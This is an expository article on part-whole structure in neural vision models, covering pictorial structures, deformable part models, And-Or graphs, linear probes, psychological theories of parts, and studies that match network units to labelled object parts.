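# Part-whole structure in neural vision models: recovering it, building it in, and testing for it

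## Explicit object models and distributed features

A neural vision model is a program that turns an image into many thousands of numbers and learns from examples how to use them, for instance to name the object in a photograph. Part-whole structure is how an object divides into parts and smaller parts, and how those parts fit together. A person describing a bicycle can name its two wheels, frame and handlebars, say roughly where each sits, and go on to the rims and spokes inside the wheels. Researchers study whether a trained network contains anything like that description, whether engineers can build one in, and how to tell whether the description matches what the network computes.

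Research on part-whole structure in vision joins two traditions. In the older one, researchers described objects by hand, as lists of parts and rules for combining them. *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2006) traces this work to the 1960s and 1970s. It says the work then lay dormant for a quarter of a century, and gives as the most obvious reason that no program could reliably get from raw pixels to symbols. In the newer tradition, neural networks get past this obstacle by learning their own features from pixels. This removes much of the hand engineering and brittleness of symbolic systems, as *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) points out, but it also removes the list of parts.

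An explicit part-whole model has a separate node for the object and each of its parts and subparts, a part-of link from each part to its whole, and stated spatial relations, such as "the front wheel sits below the handlebars". For a given image, it produces a parse tree with the whole object at the root and the smallest parts at the leaves. A neural network instead has distributed features, which are patterns of activity in which many units together represent one thing and each unit helps represent many things.

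### Parts joined by springs

The plainest explicit model that a computer can match to a photograph is the pictorial structure, an idea from 1973 that Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher (2005), in *Pictorial Structures for Object Recognition*, made fast enough for practical use. The model is a graph. Each vertex $v_i$ stands for a part, and each edge in the set $E$ stands for a spring between two parts. A candidate reading of the image, $L = (l_1, \dots, l_n)$, gives every part a location, and its cost is

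$$C(L) = \sum_{i} m_i(l_i) + \sum_{(v_i, v_j) \in E} d_{ij}(l_i, l_j).$$

The term $m_i$ measures how badly the image at location $l_i$ matches the expected look of part $i$. The term $d_{ij}$ measures how far the spring between parts $i$ and $j$ stretches. The program returns the part locations that give the lowest sum of these terms.

Suppose a model of a bicycle has three parts, a frame and two wheels, with a spring connecting the frame to each wheel. The penalty for each spring is 0.5 times the squared distance between the wheel and its ideal position relative to the frame. A photograph shows two bicycles. Candidate A is half-dismantled and brightly lit in a shop window, with its front wheel propped to one side. Candidate B is complete and stands in the shade. The rear wheel is exactly in its ideal position in both.

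| Candidate | Appearance costs | Front wheel out of place by | Spring cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 units | 0.5 × 4² = 8 | 11 |
| B | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 unit | 0.5 × 1² = 0.5 | 6.5 |

B wins, although each of its parts looks worse. If the program ignored arrangement, A would win with 3 against B's 6. The result depends on the stiffness of the springs. With a stiffness of $k$ in place of 0.5, A's total is $3 + 16k$ and B's is $6 + k$, so they tie at $k = 0.2$ and A wins if $k$ is smaller. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher estimate such values from example images and also learn which pairs of parts to connect.

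The program evaluates all the terms together instead of choosing a wheel first and then looking for a frame to go with it. Many earlier part-based methods worked in that order, and one bad early choice could ruin the whole match. Evaluating the terms together lets weak evidence add up. Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher note that a lower leg or an upper arm may be hard to find by itself in an image where the whole body can be found.

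Finding the best arrangement can take a lot of computation, because $h$ possible locations for each of $n$ parts give $h^n$ candidates, and $h$ is commonly in the hundreds of thousands or more. If the springs form a tree, the program can work inwards from the outer parts. For each possible frame position, it finds the best wheel position once and stores the result. This reduces the time to the order of $h^2 n$, which is still too slow. Restricting the springs to a quadratic form makes the time grow roughly in proportion to $h$. Because a tree has no loops, a bicycle model of this kind cannot have a third spring running directly from wheel to wheel.

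A successor, the deformable part model, made the idea competitive on hard photographs. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) combines a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, with several part filters at twice the resolution. Each part has an anchor, its ideal position relative to the root, and a quadratic penalty for being away from it. The overall score, where higher is better, is the root filter's match plus, for each part, the highest value of match minus penalty over all placements. A single deformable arrangement of parts cannot fit both side and head-on views of a bicycle, so the bicycle model has a component for each and uses the higher of the two scores. The side-view component can deform enough to fit a bicycle doing a wheelie.

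The training images were labelled only with a box around each whole object. The learning procedure therefore inferred where the parts were, selecting positions that helped distinguish bicycles from background. The resulting model has explicit nodes, links and spatial relations, but a given node need not correspond to what a person would call a wheel.

### And-Or graphs

Pictorial structures have a single layer of parts and no good way to represent alternatives. The And-Or graph of Zhu and Mumford has multiple layers and can represent alternatives. An And node lists the components of a thing, while an Or node lists alternatives, only one of which applies in any given image. Leaf nodes hold small image elements. Links between the children of an And node encode their spatial and functional relations.

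For the bicycle, the top node might be an Or node with a side view and a front view as alternatives. The side view would be an And node with a frame, handlebars and two wheels below it. Each wheel could be another Or node, with a spoked wheel and a solid disc as alternatives, and the spoked wheel would be an And node with a rim, hub and spokes below it. Starting at the top and choosing one branch at each Or node reached turns this general graph into a description of one bicycle in one image. Zhu and Mumford call this description a parse graph, which is a parse tree with the sideways relations added.

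A small tree can represent many alternative forms. In Zhu and Mumford's example, And and Or levels alternate and every node above the leaves has three children, which gives 10 And nodes, 30 Or nodes and 81 leaves. Each And node at the lower level combines three independent three-way choices, so it can take $3^3 = 27$ forms. An Or node above chooses among three such And nodes, so it has $3 \times 27 = 81$ forms. The root combines three of those Or nodes and therefore has $81^3 = 531{,}441$ forms, some of which may coincide. Categories can also share nodes, as cars and trucks share rubber wheels.

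A graph like this can allow more than one correct way to divide an object into parts. A drawn square can be divided into two pairs of parallel lines or into four right-angled corners, and Zhu and Mumford regard neither as wrong. One remedy they mention is to choose a preferred division and keep to it. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to find a single part tree for an object inside a network.

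Someone also has to supply the graph. Zhu founded an institute whose full-time annotators had by then parsed over 500,000 images and video frames covering 280 object categories, and the two authors conceded that the field had made little progress on learning the graph's structure automatically. In *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu later proposed a method that starts with a trivial grammar and adds compositions and alternatives step by step without labels. Other researchers have since tried to extract And-Or graphs from trained networks.

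### What a network stores

Convolutional networks and vision transformers are the two designs that matter for what follows, and both keep their information in a grid of vectors.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it at each position. The results from all the filters in one layer form a feature map, a grid whose cells each hold a vector with one entry (or channel) per filter. The next layer runs its own filters over that map. Between layers, pooling steps keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that slight shifts in the image matter less. The area of the image that a cell depends on, called its receptive field, grows as layers stack up. In one widely used network from 2012, the cells of the fifth convolutional layer lie 16 pixels apart, and each has 256 channels and a receptive field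 of 163 by 163 pixels. A cell centred on a bicycle's hub may therefore also cover much of the bicycle's frame.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which begins by cutting the image into squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16. The network maps each square to a vector called a patch token, which has 768 numbers in the paper's smallest model, and adds a learned vector for the square's position. An extra class token, which corresponds to no square, supplies the summary from which the network classifies the image.

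The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest model) in which they exchange information by self-attention. From each token $i$ the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, each of length $d$. Token $i$ then receives a weighted average of all the values,

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

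so a token draws most on those whose keys fit its query. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate attention heads, and adds the outcome to the token's previous contents.

Nothing in that formula gives nearby patches more weight. Every layer of a convolutional network has nearness built in, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that attention in the transformer is global from the first layer. The token for a square on the front wheel can therefore carry information from anywhere in the picture. They also stress that the network has to learn every spatial relation between patches in training, since even the position vectors start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout. They tried position codes that did reflect the layout and saw no significant gain.

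Neither design has a slot labelled "wheel". Greff and colleagues use a red apple and a green pear to show what can go wrong. If some units code colour and others code shape, the two fruits together switch on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A green apple and a red pear would switch on the same units, so the information about which property goes with which object is lost. A feature map eases the problem by keeping "red" and "apple" at the same cell, but only while the network preserves the spatial grid. Even then, when two bicycles overlap, the map doesn't specify which wheel belongs to which frame.

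### Linear probes

To find out whether a layer holds information about some property, researchers commonly fit a linear probe to it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define the probe as a simple classifier that receives the activity $h_k$ of layer $k$ and outputs class probabilities,

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b).$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The weights of the network under study, called the backbone, stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

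A linear probe on the raw pixels fed to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassified 99% of the validation images. The probes' error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do, but they make that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

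A simple way to look for parts is to label some patches "wheel", fit a probe, and test it on new images. But a probe can succeed on features that no training has shaped. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, before any training, already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Crediting training with a probe's success therefore requires a comparison with a probe on an untrained network. Success also doesn't show that later layers use the property. And a wheel probe gives only one yes-or-no answer per patch, which is at most a node in a part-whole structure, without the links or the arrangement.

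### Why tree nodes have no neurons of their own

It would be convenient if a network built a parse tree the way an ordinary program does. The program allocates memory for each node and stores the addresses of the node's parent and children there. For the next image, it clears the memory and builds a different tree.

Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, explains why a network with a fixed design cannot reassign neurons to different parts for each image. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights determine what it represents, and these weights do not change from one image to the next. A group of neurons that represented "front wheel of the left bicycle" in one photograph cannot represent "nostril" in the next, even if the new image's part-whole tree needs a nostril there. Greff and colleagues similarly note that in ordinary networks the architecture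 and weights largely determine where information flows, and neither changes after training.

Self-attention loosens the second constraint, because the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the image, but it does not remove the first. Hinton finds that even in networks where one neuron's activity switches the connection between two others, it remains unclear how to create the graph without allocating neurons on the fly.

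One way to work around the constraint is to reserve a group of neurons in advance for every possible type of part in every region of the image, as capsule networks do. Hinton calls this cumbersome and instead proposes GLOM, in which a shared pattern of activity marks all the locations that belong to one node. Neither design removes the constraint. Hinton's argument leaves open whether an ordinary network represents part-whole structure in some other form, but it implies that any nodes are more likely to be patterns that recur across the grid than particular neurons with a fixed role in every tree.

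### A part model written as a convolutional network

The difference between explicit models and networks is easy to exaggerate. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) showed that each step in matching a deformable part model to an image can be written as a network layer.

The root filter and the part filters are ordinary convolutions, and each produces a map of scores. Next, every part's map goes through a step that Girshick and colleagues call distance transform pooling. In one dimension, for a score map $f$, it computes

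$$D_f(p) = \max_q \big( f(q) - d(p - q) \big), \qquad d(r) = ar^2 + br,$$

which is the best score available to the part after the spring penalty. With the bicycle's penalty of half the squared distance, a wheel-like patch scoring 10 but lying 4 units off contributes 2, while one scoring 7 at a distance of 1 contributes 6.5 and wins. Ordinary max pooling is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside a fixed window and infinite outside it. A further convolution then adds up the root and part scores at the right offsets. Its filter is almost entirely zeros, with a single 1 per channel that marks where the part belongs relative to the root. Finally the network takes the maximum over components, such as side view and front view.

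In And-Or graph terms, the sum over parts acts as an And node and the maximum over components as an Or node. The network also satisfies Hinton's constraint. It has a channel for each part at every position before any image arrives, and the positions that give the maxima define the tree for a particular image. Allocating these channels in advance is practical for one category with eight parts. The construction also requires a model that a program can match exactly in a fixed number of steps, which generally excludes models whose links form loops. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) describes a similar layer that shifts the part by no more than the part's own size in each direction.

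Girshick and colleagues then asked what explicit parts add when the underlying features are already good. They compared histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of edge directions, with fifth-layer features from the 2012 network described above. The scores are average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007, an object detection benchmark with 20 classes, and a perfect score is 100.

| Features | Explicit parts | All 20 classes | Bicycle |
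|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | none | 25.2 | 51.3 |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7 | 60.3 |
| Fifth layer | none | 43.3 | 64.1 |
| Fifth layer | 4 | 44.2 | 64.2 |
| Fifth layer | 8 | 44.4 | 65.1 |
| Fifth layer, max-filtered | none | 45.2 | 65.3 |

Adding eight parts raises the score by 8.5 points with HOG features and by 1.1 with the learned features. The best variant in the table has no explicit parts. It takes the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood of the fifth layer, which allows some local movement, and learns three whole-object templates from the result, one for each component. Girshick and colleagues suspected that the fifth-layer filters already act as a set of shared parts. The channels they visualised were consistent with this, with one responding to cat heads, another to faces and another to the upper-left quarter of a circle.

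The last of these would suit a wheel, but the evidence is indirect. Large receptive fields could also explain why extra part filters added so little, since each cell already covers much of the object and its surroundings. The comparison comes from a single network, and detection scores don't show whether its internal "parts" are ones a person would name. The equivalence also holds in only one direction, because any deformable part model of this kind is a convolutional network, but a convolutional network need not contain a part model.

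### What an explicit model would offer an inspector

Suppose someone claims that a trained network recognises bicycles using a model of a frame and wheels joined by springs. Researchers can test for the parts by looking for activity that tracks the front wheel across many photographs and is absent for plates and clocks. They can also test the relations between parts. If a spring joins the front wheel to the frame, the network's bicycle score should drop as the wheel moves away from the frame, at a rate set by the spring's stiffness.

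It also predicts what happens when a part goes missing. Candidate B had a total cost of 6.5. Painting over its front wheel so that the mismatch there rises from 2 to 6 should raise the total to 10.5. Leaving the wheel visible but sliding it from 1 unit out of place to 4 should raise the total to 14. (Both figures assume that the program finds no lower-cost placement elsewhere in the picture.) If the network's score falls after the first edit and hardly moves after the second, the network may well have something like a wheel detector, but it has nothing that acts like the springs. An And-Or graph also makes predictions across categories. If cars and trucks share one wheel node, disabling the features that represent it should impair recognition of both but not of boats. Running that test requires first deciding which features those are and on what grounds a wheel counts as a part.

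## What makes one thing a part of another

A wheel and a bicycle are two things, and the wheel helps to make up the bicycle. Logicians give the relation "is a proper part of" three rules: nothing is a proper part of itself; if a wheel is part of a bicycle, the bicycle is not part of the wheel; and a part of a part is a part of the whole, so a rim that belongs to the wheel also belongs to the bicycle. The relation "is a kind of" obeys the same rules. For example, corgis are a kind of dog and dogs are a kind of mammal, so corgis are a kind of mammal. A network's features could therefore form a perfect tree in which no link connects a part to its whole.

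A thing is a part only with respect to some whole. A wheel is part of a bicycle, but it is also a whole made of spokes, rim and hub. Similarly, in the GLOM proposal, Hinton calls the same section of a vector a whole when he compares it with the level below and a part when he compares it with the level above. No feature is therefore a "part feature" by itself.

English speakers also use "part of" for several relations. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) distinguish six: a pedal is a component of a bicycle, a bicycle is a member of a rental fleet, a slice is a portion of a loaf, aluminium is the stuff a frame is made of, braking is a phase of riding, and a square is a place within a city. They compare these relations by whether the part has a function in the whole, whether it resembles the whole, and whether it can be removed. A pedal has a function,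 doesn't resemble the bicycle and can be removed, but the aluminium can't be removed from the frame. Mixing the relations breaks the rule that a part of a part is a part of the whole. A cyclist's elbow is part of the cyclist and the cyclist is part of a team, but the elbow is not part of the team.

Vision researchers who look for parts nearly always mean components, but networks can easily learn features that respond to stuff instead. Greff and colleagues, citing several earlier studies, warn that features that seem to detect an object often respond to a texture that usually accompanies it. For example, a feature that responds to thin crossing wires may look like a wheel detector but would also respond to a birdcage.

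### Telling parts from kinds in a network's activity

A researcher who has only a model's activations can mistake four other relations for parthood. The first is between a specific category and a more general one, as when "corgi" and "dog" describe the same animal. The second is between an object and its attribute, such as a bicycle frame and its red color. The third is spatial containment, as when a patch of lawn visible through the frame lies inside the bicycle's outline but is part of the garden. The fourth is co-occurrence, as with roads and cars.

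Suppose a network had a feature for each of these things that was active exactly when the thing was visible. A researcher runs the network on 100 photographs: 40 of cars, 40 of bicycles, 10 of dogs (4 of them corgis) and 10 of other things. Wheels are visible in 38 of the bicycle photographs and 30 of the car photographs, because the other 10 cars are shown from above. A road is visible in 36 of the car photographs and 24 of the bicycle photographs.

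| A and B | Relation | Images with A that also have B | Images with B that also have A |
|---|---|---|---|
| corgi, dog | kind-of | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| wheel, car | part-of | 30 of 68 (44%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| road, car | co-occurrence | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Kinds follow a simple rule that "dog" should be active whenever "corgi" is. Researchers can apply this rule to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The rule fails for a wheel as part of a car, because "wheel" can also be active for a bicycle. The reverse rule, that "wheel" should be active whenever "car" is, fails too, because a quarter of the cars show no wheel. Requiring either rule to hold only "usually" is worse. The road has higher percentages than the wheel in both columns, so any pair of minimum percentages that counts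 the wheel as part of the car also counts the road.

Location helps somewhat to identify parts. "Corgi" and "dog" should be active over the same patches, while "wheel" should be active over a smaller area inside the car and "road" mostly outside it. But the lawn visible behind a bicycle frame also passes this test, and location can't distinguish a red frame from its redness because both occupy the same patches. To separate these cases, the researcher has to change the scene, for example by moving the bicycle while the lawn stays in place, or by repainting the frame without changing its shape. The location test also assumes that the "car" feature is active across the whole car. If it is active only over the radiator grille, the test wrongly rejects the wheels as parts because they fall outside that area.

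### Where people draw the boundaries

None of this settles where a part begins and ends, but psychologists have proposed rules based on shape. The best known is the minima rule of Hoffman and Richards (1984). As Green explains in *Structure Constancy*, the rule is that people tend to see a boundary between parts where a surface is most sharply concave, as at a person's neck. A geometric reason to expect this is that two solid bodies pushed into each other generally meet in an inward crease. The rule identifies points on the outline but not how to join them. Under a companion, the short-cut rule, people prefer the shortest cuts that link two such points.

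Both rules have exceptions, and both concern shape alone. A car door lies flush with the bodywork, with no deep concavity around it, but most people would call it a part because it opens. The parts that the minima rule picks out may differ from the components that Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann describe.

Biederman (1987) proposed that the parts between the boundaries are simple volumes, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, which he called geons, and that people recognise objects as arrangements of them. There are at most 36 types, defined by edge properties that a viewer can detect from most angles, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. In his theory a cup and a bucket can consist of the same two geons, a cylinder and a curved handle. The handle joins the cup at the side and the bucket at the top, so a list of parts without their relations would not distinguish the two.

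Lescroart and Biederman (2013) later tested whether the brain represents the arrangement of an object's parts separately from the parts themselves. They made nine objects by putting three sets of geons into three arrangements, and showed them at varied orientations to people in a scanner. According to *Structure Constancy*, activity patterns in the visual area V3 could be used to classify the objects by arrangement, even though their parts differed, and arrangement was classified more accurately than orientation. In V1, an earlier area, orientation was easier to classify than arrangement. As with a linear probe, this result doesn't show that later stages use the information.

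Marr and Nishihara (1978) proposed that a part can have its own directions, such as top and bottom, which are used to locate the smaller parts within it. For example, a person's eyes lie on a horizontal line relative to the face even when the head tilts. For many objects, especially animals, they also gave each part a full coordinate system with its own origin. Hinton (1979), in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, accepts the nested directions but doubts that parts have their own origins. Choosing a different direction changes how an object looks to people, but he could find no case where choosing a different origin did.

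### A cube with different parts

In his main demonstration, Hinton asked more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, to imagine a wire cube sitting squarely on a table. They then had to imagine tipping it until it stood on one corner, with the diagonally opposite corner directly above, and point to where the remaining corners were. Only one person got it right. Most of the others pointed to four corners, often in a horizontal square halfway up.

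There are six. Give the bottom corner the coordinates (0, 0, 0) and the top corner (1, 1, 1). The height of any corner $(x, y, z)$, as a fraction of the vertical diagonal, is then

$$\frac{x + y + z}{3},$$

which puts three corners at one third of the height and three at two thirds. They alternate around a zigzag ring.

The parts people see in the wire cube depend on which direction they treat as top-to-bottom, even though its twelve edges stay the same. In the usual description, the cube has a square of four edges at the top, another at the bottom and four uprights. Someone who takes the diagonal as the vertical axis sees a tripod of three edges at the top, an upside-down tripod at the bottom and a ring of six between them. Hinton calls this second description the "hexahedron".

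The failed imagery task is weak evidence for this by itself, since mentally turning eight corners may simply be too much work. People also had difficulty turning a simpler object with three limbs in the same way, though less. Hinton's colour demonstration is better evidence because it changes only the grouping and keeps the object and its orientation fixed. He suggests painting the six ring edges one colour and the other six another. The colouring looks simple and is easy to remember when people see the object as the hexahedron, but it looks jumbled and they recall it poorly when they see a cube. These were all informal demonstrations, however, and Hinton gives no error rates for the colours.

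The choice of description also affects which facts people notice. Hinton asked people who knew the hexahedron whether the edges of the top tripod or those of the ring were steeper. Many chose the tripod, but the slopes are equal because each tripod edge is parallel to two ring edges. Anyone who thinks of the shape as an ordinary cube can work this out.

### Several correct divisions of one object

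The zigzag ring has more than one set of parts even by itself. Hinton describes it both as a crown, with three triangular flaps rising outward from a triangular base, and as a tilted rectangle with a triangular flap on each of its long sides.

| Description | How the six edges group |
|---|---|
| Crown | flaps {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} |
| Upside-down crown | flaps {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 1} |
| Rectangle with two flaps | rectangle ends {1, 4}; flaps {2, 3} and {5, 6} |

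There are three ways to choose the rectangle, so there are five accurate descriptions in total. A single tree cannot include all five, even with more levels of detail, because any two nodes in a tree either have nothing in common or one contains the other. The flaps {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap in edge 2, but neither contains the other.

Each description makes some changes easy to imagine and others hard. Many people who picture the crown can easily imagine folding its flaps down through the base until it is upside down. Hinton reports that the same movement is extremely hard to imagine with the rectangle, because two of the parts would have to change shape as well as position.

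The same conflict arises with ordinary objects. A typesetter divides a page of text into lines, while a reader divides it into sentences. A sentence that begins in the middle of one line and ends in the middle of the next overlaps both lines without containing either. Greff and colleagues hold more generally that what counts as an object depends on the context and the task. On that view, a page or a bicycle has no single true part tree until someone specifies a purpose.

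### The argument that people see parts explicitly

Even with many divisions available, people seem to see one at a time. Green, a philosopher, uses this to argue that human vision contains an explicit part structure. He starts with the example of a friend walking across a café. Her outline changes with every step, yet she seems to keep the same structure. Green calls this structure constancy. He says that the division into non-overlapping parts stays the same, as do the rough shape of each part and the rough place where each joins its neighbours, measured relative to the parts themselves. Her elbow, for example, moves relative to the viewer and the centre of her body, but hardly at all relative to her forearm.

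Green then compares swinging a figure's limb about its joint with moving the joint itself. Moving the joint looks like a larger and less natural change to him, even when swinging the limb alters more of the silhouette. Familiarity with bodies might explain this, so he cites an experiment by Barenholtz and Tarr (2008) that used unfamiliar shapes. They rotated one part of a shape by the same amount either about its joint or about its far end, which shifts the joint. People were significantly more likely to judge the shape with the unmoved joint as more similar to the original.

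Some theories hold that vision stores an object as a list of the image positions of its corners and curves. Such a list is compatible with every way of dividing the object into parts. Any change to the object alters the shape of some part under at least one of these divisions, so the list gives no reason to treat a swinging arm differently from a displaced one. Green concludes that vision must use separate representations for the parts and the whole, and must also represent that the parts belong to the whole. These representations are close to the nodes and part-of links of an explicit part-whole model.

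The conclusion is stronger than the similarity judgments can support. Ling and Jacobs (2007), the source of Green's rabbit-like figures, built a shape-matching program that responds to part structure without finding any parts. A page of their paper reproduced in *Structure Constancy* defines the inner-distance between two points as the length of the shortest path that stays inside the shape. For example, if two thin rods, 10 and 6 units long, are hinged end to end in a straight line, their free tips are 16 units apart. Bending the hinge to a right angle reduces the straight-line distance to $\sqrt{10^2 + 6^2} \approx 11.7$, but the path along the rods is still 16. Sliding the hinge 4 units along the longer rod shortens the path between the same two tips to 12. The inner-distance therefore stays constant when a rod swings and changes when the hinge moves, without a node for either rod.

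Green also cites evidence that inner-distance explains less well. A patient, S.M., could tell two objects apart when one part had a different shape, but not when the same parts were arranged differently, such as a cube beside a cylinder or on top of it. Inner-distances combine shape and arrangement in one set of numbers, so they don't obviously explain why one ability would survive without the other. But S.M. is only one patient, and separate processing of part shapes would not establish a stored part-of link. The psychologist John Hummel, commenting on Green's paper, disputes its claim that people divide objects into parts involuntarily, citing experiments in which doing so required attention. Green replies that much of the full description probably does need attention, but points to evidence that the division itself can happen without it.

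The philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn contrasts photographs with sentences. A sentence has a preferred division into words and phrases, but a photograph has none, because every piece depicts some piece of the scene however the photograph is cut. A grid of patch tokens is like the photograph in this respect. A researcher can select the tokens that cover a bicycle's front wheel, but can just as well select those that cover half the wheel and some lawn. Being able to select the wheel's tokens is therefore no evidence of a wheel node. For there to be one, something in the network's activity would have to group those tokens and leave the lawn out.

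### What a test has to state in advance

A researcher who claims that a network represents the front wheel as part of the bicycle should first say which relation "part of" means. If it means "component", the test needs to include things that are related to the bicycle in other ways but aren't components, such as the road, the red paint and the lawn behind the frame. Invariance to movement isn't enough evidence on its own, since a measure like inner-distance has it without representing parts.

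The level of detail also needs to be specified. If the labels mark a wheel as one part and the network's features separate the tyre from the spokes, a simple overlap score will count the finer division as an error.

A researcher then has to choose whose division of the object into parts to use. A person labelling photographs might group a bicycle's two wheels together because they look alike, while a mechanic might group the front wheel with the fork and handlebars because they turn together. The front wheel belongs to both groups and neither group contains the other, so a network that matches the mechanic must disagree with the labeller. Choosing the division after looking at the features makes a chance match more likely. If a meaningless set of features had a 5% chance of matching any one division, and a researcher could choose among five independent ones, the chance of at least one match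 would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

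## Finding parts in the features of trained networks

After choosing how to divide the bicycle into parts, a researcher looks for something in a trained network's activity that tracks each part. The simplest candidate is a single unit, or filter, meaning one channel of a feature map. A wheel unit would be active over wheels and inactive elsewhere.

### Matching single units to labels

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for such units by having people judge what each unit responded to. They used two networks with the design of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network. One had learned to name 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet collection, and the other 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, with the responsible regions highlighted. The workers named a common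 theme, marked the images that didn't fit, and placed the theme at one of six levels, from plain colours up to whole scenes.

In each layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. The object network had more units for object parts, while the scene network had more for whole objects. This would be expected if networks learn the parts of whatever they are trained to classify, since a bed is part of a bedroom. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the parts people have words for, such as eyes and noses, may not be the ones that matter for recognition. Many different sets of parts could work equally well for a network, so a search for named parts can miss some that the network uses.

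A unit's 60 strongest images reveal little about its behaviour on the rest. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, therefore replaced the workers with a large collection of images that people had already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with many kinds of concept, including 234 classes of object part. For each unit $k$, their procedure finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. It then enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image $x$ and keeps the region $M_k(x)$ above that level. Finally, it compares this region with $L_c(x)$, the region that people labelled with concept $c$:

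$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

This score, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the unit's regions and the labelled wheels each covered 1,000 pixels in total, an overlap of 77 pixels would be enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

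Human raters also checked the labels. For the fifth-layer units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In one disagreement, a person labelled a unit "windows" and the procedure labelled it "chequered", another case of confusion between a component and a texture.

Their most informative experiment tests whether single units are more likely than random directions to match concepts. They treated the 256 activations at each position of AlexNet's fifth layer as a vector $f$ and multiplied it by a random rotation $Q$, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so random directions are much less likely to match one. Training had apparently aligned some concepts with individual units.

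But the rotation removes no information. If the next layer undoes it, the network's output doesn't change. A linear probe would do equally well on the rotated features, because the weights $Qw$ applied to $Qf$ give the same result as $w$ applied to $f$. Two networks can therefore produce the same outputs while one has five times as many detectors as the other.

Ordinary training choices also change the number of detectors. Batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, reduced it markedly while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer added many detectors and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. The number of part units is therefore a poor measure of how much information about parts a network represents.

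### How many named parts have a filter

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) made a count aimed specifically at parts. It used PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. Merging labels such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel" and dropping tiny or rare parts left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. The main network was an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects.

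They turned every filter into a part detector by counting each local peak in its map as a detection, with the height of the peak as the confidence. A receptive field in the fifth layer covers most of the object, so they also fitted a regression for each filter and part to shift and resize the detected box. A detection was correct if its box and a labelled box had an intersection over union of at least 0.4. They summarised the results as average precision (AP), which is high only if the filter finds most examples of the part and rarely responds to anything else.

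Because one filter might respond only to some wheels, they also searched for sets of filters whose combined detections gave the highest AP. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best sets found so far. The table shows their fifth-layer results for bicycles, with AP out of 100.

| Part | Best single filter | Best combination found | Filters in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
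| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Bicycle handlebar | 4.1 | 9.9 | 38 |
| Bicycle saddle | 2.1 | 4.6 | 16 |
| Bicycle chainwheel | 3.0 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Mean over all 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as present in the network if its best combination scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts met that criterion. They call this modest because almost every test condition favoured the network. They showed it only the labelled boxes around objects, used images from its own training set, and corrected the boxes afterwards. Without the correction, the average score for single filters fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

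Under a more lenient criterion, a part counts as present if the combination finds more than half of its examples, however often the combination responds to other things. By that measure, 71 parts were present. Many parts thus had filters that responded to them fairly reliably but also to much else.

The filters to combine had to be chosen selectively. Using all 256 gave a mean of only 9.2, because irrelevant filters added false detections. Taking the filters that scored best individually gave 18.8, no better than one filter, because these filters tended to find the same examples.

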